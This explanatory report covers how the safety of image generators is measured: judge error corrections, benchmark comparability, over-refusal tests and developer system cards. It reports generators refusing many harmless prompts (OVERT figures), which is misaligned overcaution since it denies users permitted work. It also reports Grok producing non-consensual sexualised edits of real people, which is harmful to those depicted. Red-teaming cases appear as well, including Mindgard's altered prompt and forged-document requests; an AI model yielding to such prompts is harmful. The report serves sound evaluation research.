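When half of a generator's images are violent, the rate ShieldGemma 2 reports is almost exactly right because its misses and false alarms cancel out. As the true rate falls, the reported rate depends more on the judge's false positive rate. Eliminating violence from a generator that produces it in 5% of images would lower the reported rate only from 14.4% to 10.4%.

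With two images per prompt and independent errors, even a generator that never drew anything violent would have a risk ratio of about 20%.

### Correcting for the errors

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimate to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The method is the standard way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. For ShieldGemma 2, it gives (0.144 − 0.104) ÷ (0.904 − 0.104) = 5%, which is the true rate.

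The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes on the new images at the same rates as on the old ones, but error rates can vary widely between sets of images. In Google's own results, ShieldGemma 2's false positive rate for violence was 4.1% on the relabelled photographs and generated images from UnsafeBench, compared with 10.4% on the old images. If the new generator's images resembled the UnsafeBench images, and recall stayed the same, a true rate of 5% violent images would produce an observed rate of 8.4%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an impossible −2.5%, and a researcher who rounded that up to zero would report that the generator produced no violent images.

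The error rates are estimates too. Google had about 500 test images per policy, so the 10.4% false positive rate is based on roughly 340 safe images. That alone makes the corrected 5% uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. For LlavaGuard the uncertainty is about 16 points, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, and that difference is only 0.29 for LlavaGuard, compared with 0.80 for ShieldGemma 2. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this difference, known as Youden's J, before trusting a corrected score.

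A safer approach is to have people label a sample of the new images. In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ held up better than the 1978 formula. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = unsafe share in the sample + *λ* × (share flagged in the full set − share flagged in the sample)

The researcher chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find that 6% of 200 sampled images are unsafe, while the judge flags 17% of the sample but only 14.4% of the full set. The sample then probably has a slightly higher share of unsafe images than the full set. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate is 6% + 0.5 × (14.4% − 17%) = 4.7%. The judge's false alarms have little effect here because they raise both flagged shares and mostly cancel in the subtraction.

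### Comparisons between generators

A judge can be equally accurate on two generators but make different kinds of mistakes on each. This weakens a defense researchers sometimes give for an imperfect judge, that it treats every generator alike. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and 16% of its safe ones, but 90% of the second system's harmful outputs and 30% of its safe ones.

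There is evidence of this with images too. *Decoupled Safety Control* compares its method (DSC) with an earlier one, SGF, by adding each to SAFREE, a defence that filters unsafe meaning out of the prompt's embeddings. Four classifiers and five PhD students judged whether the images generated from 1,000 adversarial prompts contained nudity. The students did not know which method had produced each image.

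| Judge | Unsafe with SGF | Unsafe with DSC | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 42.3% | 16.7% | 25.6 |
| Q16 | 43.7% | 17.4% | 26.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 51.4% | 7.2% | 44.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48.7% | 6.9% | 41.8 |
| People | 47.9% | 13.1% | 34.8 |

If a judge had the same error rates on both sets of images, the measured difference would be the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false positive rate. This multiplier can't exceed 1, so the judge could shrink the difference but not enlarge it. Yet the difference was larger with ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4 than with the students' ratings. Either the two models' error rates changed from one method's images to the other's, or the students made enough mistakes to shrink the difference they measured. DSC scored better with all five judges, so its lead looks real, but the size of that lead is much less certain.

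Judge errors can erase or reverse a small lead between two models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same chatbot answers, from one attack on two Llama models. A human annotator's labels gave success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, a difference too small to show which was safer. One classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so the choice of judge could determine which model looked safer.

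OpenAI's service also came close to the human total, flagging 58 of the 1,040 answers compared with the annotator's 48, but only 13 of the flagged answers were the same. Most of the answers that only the service flagged were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. An overall rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming chatbots. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. On a five-point harm scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

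Correcting each score doesn't help if the researcher measures the judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. Fiedler did this with two language models' answers to biology questions, and the corrected results favoured the wrong model with high confidence. It is safer to label a sample from every generator being compared.

### When the filter and the judge make the same mistakes

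Suppose a generator produces 100 harmful images and a filter blocks 90 of them. A separate judge also catches 90% of harmful images in general. How many of the remaining ten it finds depends on whether it has the same blind spots:

| Relationship between filter and judge | Harmful images the judge finds, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 9 |
| The judge misses half of what the filter misses | 5 |
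| Same classifier and threshold | 0 |

The correction formula solves this only if the human labels used to measure the judge's recall come from images that passed the filter. In the middle row, recall is 90% on harmful images in general but only 50% on the ones that passed the filter. A researcher who used the general figure would estimate between five and six remaining harmful images instead of ten.

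Using two different models reduces the problem but may not remove it. For instance, ShieldGemma 2 was trained on labels that Gemini produced, so a Gemini judge might well miss some of the same images.

Cheng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the Stable Diffusion safety checker as its filter. The checker blocked the images from only 3% of harmful prompts. If it had also served as the judge, it would have rated every remaining image safe, and the safe response rate would have been 100%. The team instead used a majority vote of three vision-language models and measured a rate of 19.5%.

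Scores can also be misleading when a defence uses a classifier during generation and the same classifier then judges the images, because the defence may have learned to produce images that the classifier misses. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) note in *Keep It CALM* that STG, one of the methods they compared, uses an external evaluator during generation. STG gained no obvious advantage in their test, where NudeNet still flagged 84.6% of its images from one set of adversarial prompts.

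### Why new papers still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and NudeNet

*Decoupled Safety Control* and *Keep It CALM*, both from October 2026, rely mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, with NudeNet as the judge of nudity. The stated reason is that earlier papers used this combination and released their prompts and code, so new methods can be compared with old ones. The generator is also free to download and easy to modify. NudeNet flagged 96.2% of the images that the undefended generator produced from MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, which leaves plenty of room to show an improvement.

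Although the two papers share a setup, their results are not closely comparable. Both report the same 96.2% for the unprotected generator, but for SAFREE with SGF, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 42.3% and Park and colleagues report 58.1%. Their own methods scored 16.7% and 18.2%, respectively. That 1.5-point difference doesn't show which method is better, because the papers differ by almost 16 points on SAFREE with SGF.

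Some prompt sets are also tiny. *Decoupled Safety Control* uses a version of Ring-A-Bell with 79 prompts and reports 2.5% for its method with SAFREE and 5.1% for SGF with SAFREE, which correspond to two and four images.

A defence tested on an old generator can look more useful than it is on a current one. In tests by Park and colleagues, SAFREE cut the share of Ring-A-Bell images that were flagged from 79.7% to 27.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 73.4% to 72.2% on FLUX.1. Their own method, CALM, reduced the share to 7.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 43.0% on FLUX.1. Park and colleagues had to adapt SAFREE to FLUX.1 themselves, which may explain part of its failure there. The FLUX.1 results are still much more relevant to an operator of a current generator.

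Both papers include newer generators and other judges, but as additions to the main comparison. To create a better standard test, researchers would have to rerun the older defences on a newer generator, which is a lot of work for a paper about something else.

### The cost of strictness

*InGuard* notes that most safety benchmarks release only risky prompts, so they can't measure over-refusal. OVERT (Cheng et al., NeurIPS 2025) measures how often generators refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

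It has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories: individuals' privacy, organisations' public information, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. One prompt asks for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger, and another for a school nurse showing students pamphlets on safe sex. For testing, the team drew 200 prompts from each category and had a language model write harmful counterparts. Filtering left 1,785 of these. The model turned the *Macbeth* prompt into a request for a photograph of a crime scene with a lifeless body.

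A refusal meant that the system returned no image or a fully masked one. These are the averages across the nine categories:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe response rate on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through its API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
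| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The averages combine categories with very different refusal rates. FLUX1.1 Pro, which the team ran at its lowest tolerance for unsafe content, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 91% of the harmless prompts about organisations' public information, such as the opening hours of Buckingham Palace.

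The team found a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety, and described this as a fundamental trade-off. Changing one filter's threshold can't avoid the trade-off, but a better system can both reduce over-refusal and improve safety. In the table, DALL·E 3 through its API refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than Imagen 3 did. The rank correlation for the five averages alone is 0.70, and much of that comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refused almost nothing.

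Some refusals had little to do with how harmful the prompt was. In the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones. The team reports that systems refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a realistic version of the same meeting in a warehouse.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users are refused, since the team selected prompts that sound dangerous. Some refusals may also be correct under a company's own rules. For example, OVERT counts crimes in video games as harmless, but a service for children might not.

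Rewriting the prompts before generation reduced refusals but could also change their meaning. For harmless prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

The safe response rates depend heavily on whether the judges received the prompt along with each picture, as they did for the table. When they received only the picture, Stable Diffusion 3.5's rate rose from 19.5% to 70.7%, and Imagen 3 overtook FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues argue that some harms are visible only with the prompt, such as a group studying blueprints to plan an arson attack. This is convincing for crime, but the rate for sexual content also rose, from 39.7% to 90.1%, and sexual content should be obvious from the picture. The wording of the prompt may have led the judges to mark mild pictures as unsafe.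 Without human labels for the images, it's unclear which set of figures is more accurate.

### How far people disagree

People often disagree about whether an image is harmful, but every correction for judge errors in this field treats human labels as the truth. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 groups, defined by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 prompt-image pairs for harm on a five-point scale. The 1,000 pairs came from the Adversarial Nibbler competition, and each received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

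Agreement was 0.24, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The team had picked pairs on which earlier raters were split, so agreement on a random set of images would probably be higher.

Ratings differed modestly between demographic groups. If a woman and a man each rated how harmful they personally found an image, the woman would give the higher score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, so a benchmark can't remove it just by balancing the demographics of its annotators.

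Group differences mattered more for images showing bias. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 that the other panel would pass. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) likewise found that diverse raters objected to bias in images that expert raters considered safe. It also found that experts flagged some violent images that the diverse raters passed.

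One possible explanation for the difference between White and non-White annotators is that people are more sensitive to images of their own group. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which also used images from Adversarial Nibbler, tested this by removing 200 images that depicted race or nationality. The difference stayed almost the same, so those images can't explain it.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared three ordinary ways of labelling the images. Raters trained on a safety policy labelled 24% of the pairs unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%. All three agreed on 51% as safe and 9% as unsafe, and they disagreed on the remaining 40%. The policy raters and ShieldGemma would have given a generator almost the same score, even though many of the images they labelled unsafe were different.

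A judge's recall and false positive rate both depend on whose labels count as true, which limits what any correction can achieve. A benchmark could instead publish the spread of its human ratings, so that an operator could apply a stricter or looser standard. But collecting 20 or more ratings per image is expensive, and language models are not yet a good substitute for human raters. When Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a particular group would, its ratings had an average rank correlation of only about 0.23 with that group's ratings.

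## What developers and outside investigators report about deployed generators

Academic benchmarks mostly test generators that researchers can download. The main evidence about the commercial products most people use comes from developers' own safety documents, called system cards or model cards, and from outsiders who test a product or count the images it has already produced.

### OpenAI's figures

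OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published on 8 September 2026, covers GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and the faster GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a later card for Images 2.6, which came out in November, so the figures below describe the previous version.

The safeguards check the prompt and the finished image, and also analyse an uploaded picture together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. A filter that checks only the picture or only the prompt may find nothing harmful in an ordinary holiday photograph or the words "make the top see-through".

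OpenAI tested the whole system with private prompts written to produce images that break its policy, and software labelled the results. These are the figures for Sunburst, with the older Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown | Harmful image shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
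| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Flare showed a harmful image for 1.41% of the prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in harmful images between the new models and Images 2.0 is statistically significant.

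OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages narrow it down. For extremism, the smallest set that fits all the published figures has 39 prompts, so the fall from 2.56% to zero would mean one failed image became none. With 39 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 7% would still have no failures about one time in 17. The figures for the sexual category fit a set of 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst.

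The "blocked" column is also hard to interpret. OpenAI labels these cases as unsafe generations that it blocked, but defines them as prompts that its safeguards stopped. If a filter stopped a prompt that would have led to a harmless picture, that mistake would presumably count as a success. All the prompts were meant to cause violations, so the test can't show how often the system blocks innocent requests, and OpenAI gives no other figure for that. For an earlier product, image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) measured both over-refusal and harmful output, using automated tests built from human red-teamers' prompts.

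Even a single product's score can differ between system cards. In OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, 0.9% of the images were harmful and got past both filters. Five months later, OpenAI reported 1.64% for the same product. The prompts, the filters or the automated judge may have changed, but readers can't tell which.

OpenAI warns that neither test reflects ordinary traffic. Estimating how many harmful images reach users would require knowing how often people send prompts like those in the tests. If one in every 10,000 of the 4 billion images made each week with OpenAI's products came from a prompt as hostile as the test prompts, a failure rate of 1.09% would mean about 4,400 harmful images a week. The true number could be far higher or lower.

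OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 would produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, a harm that public image benchmarks barely cover. A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures and in a few cases found them accurate enough to help. OpenAI then wrote a biological policy for images and tested its monitor on 772 images. It describes the monitor's precision and recall as comparable to those of its text safeguards, but doesn't publish either number.

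### Google and Black Forest Labs

Google publishes much less about the safety of its image generators. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) are the model cards for Nano Banana 2 and for a smaller model released in June. Both list the same policies, on child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. The list isn't complete, but it is odd that it omits gore, since Google's own image classifier has a policy for it.

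Both cards also describe the same layers of protection, including filtering the training data, further training on human feedback, and safety filters in the product. Specialist teams look for weaknesses by hand, automated tests run throughout training, and evaluators outside the development team run separate tests. Neither card gives a rate for harmful images or wrongful refusals, though the June card gives 130 image-quality scores, each with a margin of error, comparing Google's models with those of OpenAI, xAI and others.

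For more on safety, Google refers readers to the cards for the underlying language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives figures such as a 3.1% change in text safety and a 10.4% change in unjustified refusals compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures cover text answers, including answers about pictures, but not the images that Nano Banana 2 generates. The changes are also of little use without the Gemini 2.5 Flash results they are measured against.

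Anyone can download Black Forest Labs' open models and remove the filters, so its card for FLUX.2 dev, from November 2025, puts more weight on changes to the model itself. The company filtered the training data, trained the model further to resist abuse, and had outside testers try to make child abuse images and intimate images of people without their consent, both with text alone and with an uploaded picture. It reports high resilience but gives no rate. The harms it chose are more specific than OpenAI's categories. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious satire and jailbreak attempts.

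### Outside tests of the same products

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) also tested two image generators on the public T2ISafety prompts. According to its project page, Google's Nano Banana Pro was safe 52% of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 40% of the time. Both did badly on violence and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro often altered a request and drew something milder, while Seedream tended either to block the request or to produce a highly toxic picture.

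Google's 52% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts, the policies and probably the judges differ. On the benchmark that produced the 52%, Li and colleagues had found SDXL, a model from 2023, safe on 83% of the toxicity prompts, yet few people would call it better protected than Nano Banana Pro. More likely, Nano Banana Pro scored lower because the judge was stricter or because the newer model draws what people ask for more faithfully. The comparison with Seedream is more useful, because both generators were given the same test.

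Different definitions of harm can produce an even larger gap. In its September card, OpenAI reports that Images 2.0 showed harmful images for 2.45% of the prompts about wrongdoing. But when Zhu and colleagues tested GPT Image 2, which is from the same generation, about 90% of their requests led to a clearly harmful picture, such as a forged record. OpenAI's policy may allow many of those pictures, and its filters may work differently for developers than in ChatGPT. Either way, the 2.45% figure should give little reassurance to a bank worried about forged documents.

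Outsiders also find individual prompts that hardly change a failure rate measured over thousands of prompts, but that thousands of people can copy. *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (B2B News, June 2026) reported that Mindgard, a British security company, had got sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT by slightly altering a harmless-looking prompt that people were already sharing to make funny images. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

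### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly in the same thread, which allowed outsiders to count these pictures.

The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images of Women and Children* (2026). The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days and used an AI tool to help classify them. About 65% were sexualised, which scales up to 3 million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone is about 1% either way for the first estimate and roughly 20% for the second.

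Classification errors and the definition of what to count matter more for the larger number. The group counted photorealistic images of people in sexual poses or situations, or in underwear or swimwear. It didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't say how many of the 3 million images were edits of real photographs, or how many of the people shown had consented. Some images may have shown invented characters or the users themselves.

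Two other counts used different definitions and dates. *The New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a European research group, found that 53% of about 20,000 images from the week after Christmas showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. All three counts suggest that making such images was a very common use of the product, and no plausible error rate in the classifiers would change that conclusion.

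On 9 January, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, X said it had stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot itself by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round some days later.

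Britain's Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both regulators set out to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks to users and acted to reduce them, which they can't determine from the researchers' count of images. Opening an investigation does not mean that a regulator has found that the company broke the law.

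### What a developer's test would have caught

A test of only ten attempts could have found the undressing problem before release. If a request for such an edit works even half the time, all ten will fail in only about one test in a thousand. The risk was also publicly known, since OpenAI had listed the transformation of uploaded pictures first among the new risks in its card for GPT-4o's image generation nine months earlier.

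But the test would have needed uploaded photographs and a policy that treats a picture of a stranger in a bikini as a violation. Sets of text prompts, such as T2ISafety's, contain no photographs to edit. Images of naked adults would have been easier to catch, but a judge using ShieldGemma 2's rule on sexually explicit content would probably have passed most of the bikini pictures. A developer could therefore have run thousands of edits and reported a high safety rate.

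Testing single prompts would not have predicted the number of these images on Grok, because it depended on how visible the feature was, how easily users could copy each other's requests, and whether the results appeared under the victim's own post. A developer can monitor these factors after release and stop a feature when one kind of request suddenly becomes common. Outsiders can monitor only public images and could not sample similar ones made in private chats, so the counts for Grok are not evidence that other products had less of this problem.

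### Why the prompts stay private

Developers give two main reasons for withholding test prompts. The first is overfitting: once a test is published, a model can be trained to pass it, and the test stops being a good one. Google says in its model cards for earlier Gemini models that it keeps some prompt sets even from its own developers to prevent this. The second is misuse. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues withheld their prompts because others could use them to generate harmful images.

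The case for secrecy is stronger for child sexual abuse images, because the test material is illegal. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes two checks. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, so it can't recognise new ones. For those, OpenAI runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on uploads. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market and argues that their developers have little incentive to publish accuracy figures. It suggests that developers report results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, which they could do without releasing any images. OpenAI now lists a model card for its own child-abuse image classifier.

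Developers can reasonably keep the prompts for ordinary safety tests secret too, but that doesn't explain why they leave out the number of prompts in each category, the instructions to the judge, or how often people agreed with the automated labels. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a falling failure rate means better safeguards, easier prompts or a more lenient judge. A developer could also protect the test by letting only an outside laboratory run the private prompts and check a sample of the images by hand, which would give the public a second opinion on the score.
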